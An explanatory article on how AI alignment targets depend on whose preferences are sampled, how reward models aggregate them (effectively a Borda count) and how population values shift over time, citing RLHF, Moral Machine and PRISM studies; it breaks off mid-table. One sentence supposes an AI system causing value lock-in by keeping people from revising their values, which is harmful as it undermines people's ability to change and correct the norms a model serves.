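# Aligning AI to human values that differ between people and change over time

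## What an alignment target is and why it might move

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. The alignment target is what developers want a system's behaviour to conform to. It can consist of a user's instructions, the preferences of many people, a list of written principles, or values in some broader sense. The makers of chat assistants usually base much of the target on human judgments. They collect many thousands of judgments about which of two answers is better, then train the system to produce the kind of answer people chose. But people disagree and change their minds, so the target depends on whom the developers asked and when.

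### One assistant and its crowd

The AI company Anthropic built an early assistant in this way, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researchers recruited US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and others on the freelancing site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80% of the data. Workers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate exercise meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They threw out choices that workers had marked as barely a preference and gave the remaining 160,000 or so comparisons equal weight.

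As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm uses those comparisons unchanged in 2030 to train an assistant for schoolteachers in Indonesia. Bai and colleagues found that their model predicted people's choices between helpful replies at very nearly the right rates, but they limited this claim to users who are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". That distribution does not represent the Indonesian teachers well, or anyone else in 2030. Even people in the same country at the same time can disagree, as Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

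### From judgments to behaviour

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the standard training sequence, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers split these rankings into pairs and used them to train a reward model, a learned function that scores an output by how much people are likely to like it. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for changing it too much. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After the contractors' work is finished, the model is deployed to other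 people, who use it for their own purposes.

Written principles can replace some of the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, another Anthropic method, a model judges outputs against a list of principles, and its judgments serve as the training feedback. The target still depends on particular people at a particular time, because somebody chose the principles and the meaning of a word like "harmful" depends on how its readers currently understand it.

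The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues did this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the one they rejected.

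The function r takes a prompt and an answer as inputs, but not who chose the answer or when. Suppose answer a beats answer b in 70% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That gap fits a population in which everybody wavers and picks a seven times in ten. It fits equally well if 70% of people firmly prefer a and 30% firmly prefer b, or if 90% chose a in the first half of the data and only 50% in the second, in which case a no longer has a lead. The formula assumes the first population, in which everyone shares one unchanging scale of liking, with noise on top (variation in a person's answers that reflects no change in what they value). OpenAI's data would have been a poor guide to which population it had, because to save money it had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

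There is some evidence that a fitted reward model can predict the choices of people it wasn't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. But all five groups belonged to one hired team, working in the same period under the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would predict choices made in Indonesia or in 2030. A developer could add the labeller's group or the date as a further input. Ouyang and colleagues suggest conditioning models on the preferences of particular groups, but they think it would be difficult to decide which groups.

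### What the target could consist of

An alignment target can be based on things other than choices between answers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with and finds a problem with each.

| Target | The system does what... | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | It may be too literal: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
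| Expressed intentions | the user means it to do | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that hurt them, wish others ill, and learn to want less when they have little |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | A fully informed person can still have cruel or self-destructive ends |
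| Interests or well-being | is objectively best for the user | An act can serve someone's interest and still be wrong, and interests conflict |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | People disagree about values and about who may choose them |

In RLHF as OpenAI practised it, contractors stated preferences about answers to prompts that other people had written, while guessing what those people intended. The method therefore fits none of these rows neatly.

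The candidate targets also differ in how fast they can move. An instruction may last a minute, whereas a person's interest in food and shelter hardly changes. A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another at a given time, while a value is a standard the person uses to judge options, and is usually more general and more lasting. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) explains the appeal of values in similar terms, saying that preferences rest on our present understanding of the options, while values are supposed to be what we really care about. Gabriel concedes, however, that in practice a system would have to align with some set of beliefs about value, since nobody can give it value itself. Like preferences, those beliefs differ between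 people and change over time, so a target made of them will still move, though probably more slowly.

### What can move it

When developers build the target by combining what many people hold, it has this general form:

G(t) = F(u1(t), …, un(t); weights)

G(t) is the target at time t. Each u represents one person's preferences at that time as a score for every option, and the weights set how much each person counts. F is the aggregation rule, which combines many people's preferences into one ranking or score. The simplest F is a weighted average.

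An alignment target can move because different people are sampled, even if nobody changes their mind. If 70 of 100 people like blunt answers in one year's sample, and 40 of 100 do in the next year's sample from somewhere else, the majority has flipped. This is a composition effect. InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, most of whom OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees. A different waitlist would have led to different prompts and, to some degree, a different target.

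Somebody also has to choose the rule F. If a developer replaces the average with a rule that gives priority to the worst-off, the target changes immediately. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions, so any choice of rule is open to objection.

The target can also move because the values of people or populations change over time. Here, value drift means this change, with no judgement on whether it is for the better. Writers on AI safety also use the phrase for a change in an AI system's own goals, for instance when a system comes to interpret its goals differently as it learns. That is a separate problem, because a system whose goals stay fixed can still become misaligned when people's values change.

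Changing how G is measured can change the estimate of G even when G stays the same. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluations, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The new instructions changed the order of priorities in the data.

Last, the AI system can affect the u's. Its influence is the difference it makes to how a person's preferences develop, compared with its doing nothing. Bai and colleagues may have seen a small case of this. The gaps in Elo rating between some of their models were narrower than in an earlier experiment in the same project. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but they allowed that the crowd of workers might have changed, which would be a composition effect, or that the workers' expectations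 might have changed after they spent time with better models, which would be influence.

### The moving-target argument

One can put the worry as an argument with four premises.

1. A system is aligned to the extent that its behaviour conforms to its alignment target.
2. The right alignment target is an aggregate of people's subjective preferences. (This is the disputed premise.)
3. Developers train the system on a snapshot, that is, on preference data from one period which they use as if it held for all later periods.
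4. After that period the aggregate changes. People enter and leave the population, and those who stay revise their preferences, sometimes under the system's own influence.

It follows that a system can be aligned when it leaves the laboratory and misaligned some years later although nothing inside it has changed.

Premise 2 is popular but not obvious. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes a version of it, which it lists among four common theses: that a system with many principals (the people it acts for) should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. Gabriel objects that people's choices cannot settle what ought to happen, because people could be mistaken. If some things are right or wrong whatever anyone prefers, a change in opinion does not move the target, and a system that follows the change may be getting worse. Whether anything is right or wrong in that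 way is an old dispute in metaethics. Developers who reject the premise would still face the practical problem, because they would have only people's beliefs to go on. The same argument would then apply to the best evidence about the target instead of the target itself.

Premise 4 has a different kind of gap. A change in the aggregate matters only if it is large enough to affect which behaviour ranks best, and we have to measure whether it is.

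A system trained on old comparisons won't keep up with changing preferences, even if its target is defined as "whatever people prefer at the time", a definition that would never need revising. Training gives the system scores that fit the old choices, and these scores stay the same until somebody collects new comparisons. Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons and updated their models roughly every week for about five weeks, so refreshing the data is at least feasible over a short project. They did this to get better data from better models, not to track changes in people's values, and five weeks would have been a short time for that purpose.

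Premise 3 describes common practice, if the critics are right. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) reports that most current work treats values as stable targets that developers specify in advance, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds the same assumption in methods for learning moral preferences. Neither gives a figure for how common it is. On the related question of whose values count, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 91% of the papers it reviewed referred to no specific group of people. Other researchers want to abandon the assumption that values are static. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers, found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and sometimes missing, and proposed defining it as an ongoing process between humans and machines. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds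 and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) give the example of a system with fixed priorities that falls behind as the public grows more concerned about the environment.

Besides falling behind, a snapshot can also keep values from changing. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that alignment that does not adapt risks lock-in, in which earlier values persist because a system keeps people or institutions from revising them. Premise 4 then fails, and the system continues to match its target because it has stopped the target from moving, which few people would call a success.

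### Three problems of specification

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, divides the difficulty of saying what a system should align with into a normative, an epistemic and a dynamic problem. The normative problem is to decide what the target should be, which in the formula above means choosing F, the weights and what kind of thing u represents. The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. Großmann imagines a system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. The help is harmless as far as anyone knows, until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction. The same help may then no longer meet the target, because the facts have changed even though nobody's values have.

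The dynamic problem is that the target changes. Großmann points to views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were widespread a few decades ago and that many people would now reject. He adds that AI systems may cause some of this change, an effect he calls performative target shift but does not measure. For example, everyday interactions with AI might make people more willing to accept machines that act on their own.

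Großmann concludes from all this that alignment is not well defined. That seems too strong for the dynamic problem alone. Once someone has fixed F, the weights and the population, G(t) has a definite value at every t, though keeping up with it may take a lot of work. The normative problem does leave G undefined, because there is no function to evaluate until someone makes those choices. Großmann considers the reply that a fair process could make them, and answers that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process.

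Influence connects the dynamic problem to the normative one. If the u's at a later date depend on which system people have been using, then each possible system leads to its own future G. Each of two designs could satisfy the people it had helped to shape, and the formula gives a developer no reason to prefer one set of people to the other.

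## How the target depends on who is counted and how they are combined

If everyone ranked all possible answers in the same order, a developer could ask anyone, combine the replies by almost any rule and get the same alignment target. The more people disagree, the more the target depends on the developer's choices, starting with whom to ask.

### How much people differ

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gathered 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories through a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The site varied nine factors at once, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's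 choices. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They also strongly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their nine estimates were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also showed a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and the physically fit.

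These visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn that they probably resemble the part of the population that is online and likes technology. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so a simple pooled average counts the country with the most respondents over 4,000 times as heavily as the one with the fewest. The top country has more respondents partly because it has more people and partly because more of them enjoy that sort of website. The average would change if the site became popular somewhere else.

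*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, a very different kind of judgment from choosing who dies. In late 2023 the researchers paid 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They asked for some conversations about the participants' values and some about topics that divided their communities. After writing an opening message, a participant saw replies from up to four models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

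The models' ranking depended on who did the rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US, a small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Chance may explain part of these differences, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings. Different groups also ask about different things, so a model might do badly in one region because it is bad at that region's topics. But people also disagreed about replies to the same question. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists, and they differed over which replies they liked.

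Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people at random, took the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the rest of the population. Larger representative panels mostly chose better than smaller ones. A panel of 100 American men tended to choose worse for Americans in general than a representative panel of the same size. A panel of 100 white Americans chose slightly better than the representative panel for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, so a developer who checked only the overall average would have preferred the all-white panel.

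No panel could have pleased everyone. Even the model that Americans chose most often had only a 45% chance of being a given person's favourite out of four models. This is one reason to consider keeping several targets instead of one.

PRISM relied on online workers who spoke English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a YouGov survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, the researchers wrote or selected three of the replies to represent two opposite values and a balance between them, such as traditional against secular-rational values, or survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) against self-expression. The fourth reply was a standard Llama model's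 default response.

Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but in all five countries a substantial share of people fell in every quadrant, such as traditional and survival-minded, or secular and self-expressive. So a developer who set a separate target for each country would still face disagreement within each country.

The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied far less than people did. When the models answered in English, nearly all their replies were secular and self-expressive, in a range that covered only 41% of the human scores. That figure is approximate, because another language model classified the replies and was right 80–91% of the time on those whose leaning the researchers knew. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

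*Same question, different history* (2026) sums up several earlier studies in which models' answers to global survey questions leaned towards US and European positions and their cultural outlook resembled that of wealthy English-speaking societies. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (September 2026) compared answers from 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with the opinions of people who have a stake in medical AI. One issue was whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. Among medical professionals, 57% of Americans favoured adapting, against 47% of Spaniards and 35% of Germans. The models showed the opposite pattern, leaning towards consistency when prompted in English and towards adaptation when prompted in German. Overall, they failed to match stakeholders' opinions in two cases out of three. The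 study covers only medicine, but it suggests that prompting a model in a language doesn't reliably produce the opinions of its speakers.

### What people share

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for agreement, whereas the researchers above all set out to measure differences. They think morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. If so, we should expect every society to approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

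They tested this on anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, a sample meant to represent all regions of the world. Two of them read 3,460 paragraphs and marked where a behaviour counted as good or bad, and a third reader who didn't know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. They found 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour counted as good. The exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

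The method partly explains the near-perfect score. The coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The average society's records contained evidence for only 4.4 of the seven values, and no evidence either way on the rest. The coders' first judgments agreed only moderately overall and poorly on fairness, mainly because the third coder had counted generosity in general. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, objects that the theory neglects disgust and purity, so the seven values may leave out a part of morality on which societies differ more. Still, the study found no clear counterexample in any of the 60 societies. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the test to 196 more societies, using software that counts morally loaded words in accounts of them. They again found most of the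 seven values in most societies, though counting words is a cruder way to detect approval than reading.

Even at face value, these findings don't settle what an assistant should do when two shared values conflict. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages with such a conflict, half of them between helping one's family and helping one's group. Suppose a teacher asks an assistant to help her nephew get a job at her school ahead of better candidates. People who agree that family loyalty and fairness are both good may still rank the assistant's possible replies differently.

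In the Moral Machine study, Awad and colleagues checked six respondent traits, including age, sex, income and religiosity, and none split people into groups with opposite preferences. The country clusters differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. So people may largely agree about what is good but disagree about how much each good thing matters. When only one shared value is at stake, almost any sample will give a developer the same answer. When more than one is at stake, the developer needs a rule for combining the answers of people who weigh them differently.

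### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose that an assistant can answer a request in three ways, and the people a developer consults rank them like this:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person ranks the answers consistently. For example, people may prefer answer A to B by 65% to 35%, B to C by 75% to 25%, and C to A by 60% to 40%. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it. Whichever answer the developer picks, there is another that a majority prefers.

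One might hope that a cleverer rule avoids such trouble, but Arrow's theorem limits that hope. With at least three options and at least two people, no rule that turns everyone's rankings into one complete and consistent group ranking can meet all four of his conditions:

1. The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
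3. The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two, and not on what they think of any third option.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting satisfies all four conditions but, as the cycle shows, doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Other rules do, but they break one of the conditions, most often the third. The theorem doesn't imply that every rule is equally bad, since a rule might break a condition only in rare cases. But a developer who wants to turn people's rankings into a single scale of scores has to give up one of the conditions, and standard reward models give up the third.

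### How a reward model combines people

Developers usually train a reward model by pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks the options by Borda count, so developers are using a voting rule though they didn't set out to choose one.

With three options, a Borda count gives each person's first choice 2 points, the second choice 1 and the last choice 0, and averages over people. In the example this gives:

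- A: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05
- B: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.10
- C: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85

B wins narrowly. The pairwise results give the same numbers, because an option's Borda score is the sum of its vote shares against each of the others. A gets 65% against B and 40% against C, so its score is 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05.

That second way of counting explains the theorem. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who choose a over b, and suppose the developer compares every pair equally often and has unlimited data. Training adjusts the score r(a) until any further change would make the recorded choices less probable. At that point the following holds for every option a:

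Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), where both sums run over all the other options b

The left side is the total vote share the model predicts for a, and the right side is the total a actually received, its Borda score. Raising r(a) raises every term on the left, so the option with the larger total on the right must get the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit always exists.

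For the three groups, the fitted scores are roughly 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. The model then predicts that about 48% of people choose A over B, but 65% do. The predicted totals match the observed ones, but each pairwise prediction is far from the observed share because no single scale can represent a cycle. An assistant trained towards the highest score would give answer B, although nearly two thirds of people prefer A.

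Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model "hidden context". The chooser's identity and the date are both examples. Fitting a reward model to comparisons from several years would therefore combine preferences by Borda count across years as well as people.

They also propose detecting the problem by having the model estimate a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide spread can indicate disagreement, though it doesn't settle whose preference should prevail. They tried this on comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues, some of which rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their model detected the conflict between the two aims without being told which aim each comparison rewarded.

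### Small changes that alter the winner

When Borda scores are close, small changes in the sample or the set of options decide the outcome. The table gives some variations on the example.

| Situation | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 | B |
| Four points more of A's supporters, four fewer of B's | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.81 | A |
| Original population, without C | 0.65 | 0.35 | – | A |
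| The four-point change, plus a near-copy of C | 1.57 | 1.81 | 1.31 | B |
| Original population, a quarter of A's supporters pretend to like B least | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | A |

In the second row, 44% of the sample like A best and 31% like B best. This is a composition effect, which may have arisen because the developer recruited on a different website or because a younger generation replaced an older one. A shift of two percentage points would have been enough to change the winner, and with Borda scores this close, ordinary sampling error could change it too.

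The third row shows how the count breaks the condition from Arrow's list. C came last in the original count, and nobody would have trained an assistant to give that answer, but removing it turns B's narrow win into a 65 to 35 loss. B led because of its large margin over C, so the result depended on the developer's decision to include C in the comparisons.

The target also depends on how often the developer compares each pair. Suppose that, to save money, the developer never compares A with B directly and instead infers their order from how each does against C. B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 40% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, B should then beat A about 82% of the time, but it actually does so only 35% of the time.

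For the fourth row, suppose people can't tell a new answer from C and split evenly between the two. B now beats two versions of C by a wide margin, where before it beat only one, and overtakes A. Near-copies are a realistic worry for chatbots, because developers usually produce the options by sampling several replies from a model. Zhang and colleagues found that for 60–80% of their requests, four replies sampled in this way included no traditional one, or no survival-minded one.

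If an option never appears, nobody can choose it, so the data can't show that anyone wanted it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only offers secular replies, people can only compare one secular reply with another. To test how much this matters, the researchers tried to steer models towards each of the four values, using comparisons from PRISM. With the original replies, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the untuned ones at expressing the chosen value only about half the time. The researchers then asked a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" and used those instead. The win rates rose to around 70–90%. They later used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries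 for a public dataset called Community Alignment.

The Moral Machine's results also depended on the options it offered, because visitors had to choose one group to kill. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar choices to about 2,350 people in the US and the UK, and gave half of them the extra option of treating both groups equally. Of the people who had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the extra option chose equal treatment. A developer who used only the forced choices would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by sex, while the answers from the other group suggest that most people want cars to treat men and women equally.

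*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, objected that equal treatment was more attractive because it was the only one of the three options that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray had tried a less appealing version in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex. The reply also reported data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each factor and could leave it in the middle. Most of the strong preferences survived, including the one for sparing the young. On sex and fitness, where the original preferences had been weak, the most common setting was equality. On social status, people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider. The sliders started at a position based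 on each user's earlier choices, which may have kept some people near those choices. Both sides accept that how a question is asked affects the answer, but they disagree about how much. The evidence suggests that it depends on the topic, since the preference for sparing the young seems much more stable than the preference for sparing high-status people.

The last row of the table concerns honesty. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how the scores work have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If a quarter of A's supporters claim to like B least, B's score drops and A wins. If all of them do it, C wins, even though they like C least. Paid contractors rating a chatbot's replies probably have little reason to try this, but an organised group might try it on a subject it cares about.

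### Basic conditions that reward learning can break

Borda count can also overrule a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but the Borda scores are 1.20 for A and 1.40 for B, so a reward model would score B above A. Some people would call this a virtue, because B is everyone's first or second choice while 40% rank A last. But it means that "what most people prefer" is a poor description of what a reward model learns.

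Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that standard methods of turning preferences into a reward function can violate basic axioms of this kind. One axiom, which the last example violates, is that scores should follow the majorities whenever these form a consistent ranking. Another is Arrow's second condition, often called Pareto optimality, which says that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should score higher. A pure Borda count always meets this condition, but a reward model can violate it because it computes scores from features of the answers and so can't score each answer independently.

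A very crude reward model might be able to learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. Suppose it is trained on comparisons between answers of 100, 110 and 200 words. Everyone prefers the 110-word answer to the 100-word one, and both to the 200-word one. Two of the three comparisons favour the shorter answer, and the lengths differ much more in those two, so the model learns that shorter is better. It then scores the 100-word answer highest, even though everyone prefers the 110-word one. Modern reward models are far more flexible, so such failures should be rarer, but flexibility alone doesn't rule them out.

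### Ways out

Real disagreement may have more structure than Arrow's first condition assumes. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majorities can't cycle if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of people, the favourite of the person in the middle then beats every other option. The three groups in the example don't fit on such a line, because the middle option can't be anyone's last choice, and A, B and C are each somebody's last choice.

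Some choices between answers plausibly have this shape. A reply can be blunt, tactful or somewhere between, and few people would rank the middle option last. The replies in Zhang and colleagues' survey look similar, with two that favour opposite values and one that balances them. But answers usually differ in more than one way, such as tone, length and political slant, and majorities can cycle again once options vary along two dimensions. To find out how often they do, researchers would need many people to rank the same answers. Community Alignment partly meets this need, because at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, but they picked one reply out of four and didn't rank the rest.

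Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings, because the theorem applies only to rules that ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college applications. Most of its users are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose that these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 point of satisfaction from seeing this information, while the other 20% each gain 10 points because it tells them how they can afford college. In pairwise comparisons, 80% of users prefer answers without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. But including it would raise average satisfaction by −0.8 + 2.0 = 1.2 points per user. If the developer collected scores instead of comparisons and fitted a model to them by least squares,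 a standard statistical method, the model would learn these averages and keep the information.

That works only if one person's point is worth the same as another's. If the well-off students used the scale more freely and marked the same mild annoyance as a loss of 3 points, the average would become −0.4 and the information would disappear, although nobody would feel any differently. Kirk and colleagues had people rate replies on a slider partly because ratings show how strongly someone prefers a reply, but they concede that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are. A developer could stretch everyone's scores to cover the same range, but that assumes everyone has equally much at stake, which is false in the Pell Grant case. The scores should have shown how much each person had at stake. The economist Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds if we know the strength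 of each person's preferences but cannot compare it between people. Money or time could serve as a common measure, but the same amount of either matters differently to rich and poor people.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) accept that people's input will diverge. They argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, when deciding who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. This is a case for choosing the rule openly, because a developer who pools comparisons and fits a reward model has already chosen something close to a Borda count, perhaps without knowing it. A deliberate choice would depend on the use. If the options are samples from one model and many are nearly identical, a rule that ignores copies makes sense, and Borda count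 is a poor choice because copies affect its result. If an answer that a large minority hates would do real damage, the developer may want a rule that favours compromises, and Borda count looks better.

Großmann's objection to fair processes applies to this proposal too, since people who disagree about answers may also disagree about rules. Choosing the rule openly won't settle that, but it would give people something specific to object to. The Indonesian teachers whose assistant learned from American crowdworkers could find out whose comparisons it used, which answers were on offer and how close the scores were, all of which would be hard for them to learn now.

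## How the values of a population change over time

Even if a developer settles whom to ask and how to combine the answers, repeating the procedure every few years can give different results because the population changes. Sociologists have studied such changes for decades, mostly with surveys that ask a new sample of people the same question each time. They distinguish three processes.

A cohort is a group of people born around the same time. Cohort effects arise when younger cohorts with different views replace older ones. Period effects come from events that change the views of people of all ages at once, such as a recession or a court ruling. Age effects are changes in people's views that tend to happen as they get older, whenever they were born. Having children, for instance, may change someone's mind about how much children should obey.

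### Change without persuasion

To get the average support for a view, multiply each cohort's share of the population by its level of support and add up the results. When the average changes between two dates, the change splits exactly into two parts:

ΔG = Σ Δw × s̄ + Σ w̄ × Δs

Here w is a cohort's share, s is its support, Δ marks the change between the two dates, and a bar marks the average of the values at those dates. The first sum is the part of the total change due to changing shares, and the second is the part due to changing support within cohorts.

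In a hypothetical population, an older cohort makes up 60% of people and a younger one makes up 40%. Some view has the support of 30% of the older cohort and 70% of the younger one, so average support is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46%. The table shows three ways support could look some decades later.

| Situation | Older cohort | Younger cohort | Average support | Due to shares | Due to change within cohorts |
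|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% of people, 30% support | 40% of people, 70% support | 46% | – | – |
| Shares reverse | 40%, 30% | 60%, 70% | 54% | +8 | 0 |
| Shares reverse, both cohorts gain 5 points | 40%, 35% | 60%, 75% | 59% | +8 | +5 |
| Shares reverse, both cohorts lose 10 points | 40%, 20% | 60%, 60% | 44% | +8 | −10 |

In the second row, a minority view has become the majority view without anyone changing their mind, so this is a composition effect. In the last row, support has fallen by ten points in both cohorts, but the average is only two points lower because the more supportive cohort has grown. The average can therefore stay almost flat while many people change their minds.

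The split is arithmetic and doesn't identify causes. The second sum combines period effects, age effects and any change in who belongs to a cohort, for example through migration.

### Why surveys cannot fully separate the three processes

A person's age is the current year minus their year of birth. Anyone who knows two of these numbers knows the third, so it is impossible to compare people who differ in only one of them. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, set out the consequences. In the simplest case, where each process moves opinion in a straight line, the model is:

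support = constant + a × age + p × year + c × birth year

If we add any number v to the slopes for age (a) and birth year (c) and subtract it from the slope for year (p), the predictions change by v × (age + birth year − year), which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of slopes therefore fit the data equally well, and a larger survey wouldn't narrow them down. The data determine only certain combinations, such as a + p, which is how fast support changes within a cohort over time, and p + c, which is how fast support changes among people of a given age.

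For a made-up example, suppose that support rises by 1 point a year within each cohort and by 1.5 points a year among people of any given age. All three of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Each year of ageing (a) | Each calendar year (p) | Being born a year later (c) | Yearly rise if events stop mattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events and cohorts | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ageing and cohorts | +1 | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
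| Events, with ageing pulling the other way | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |

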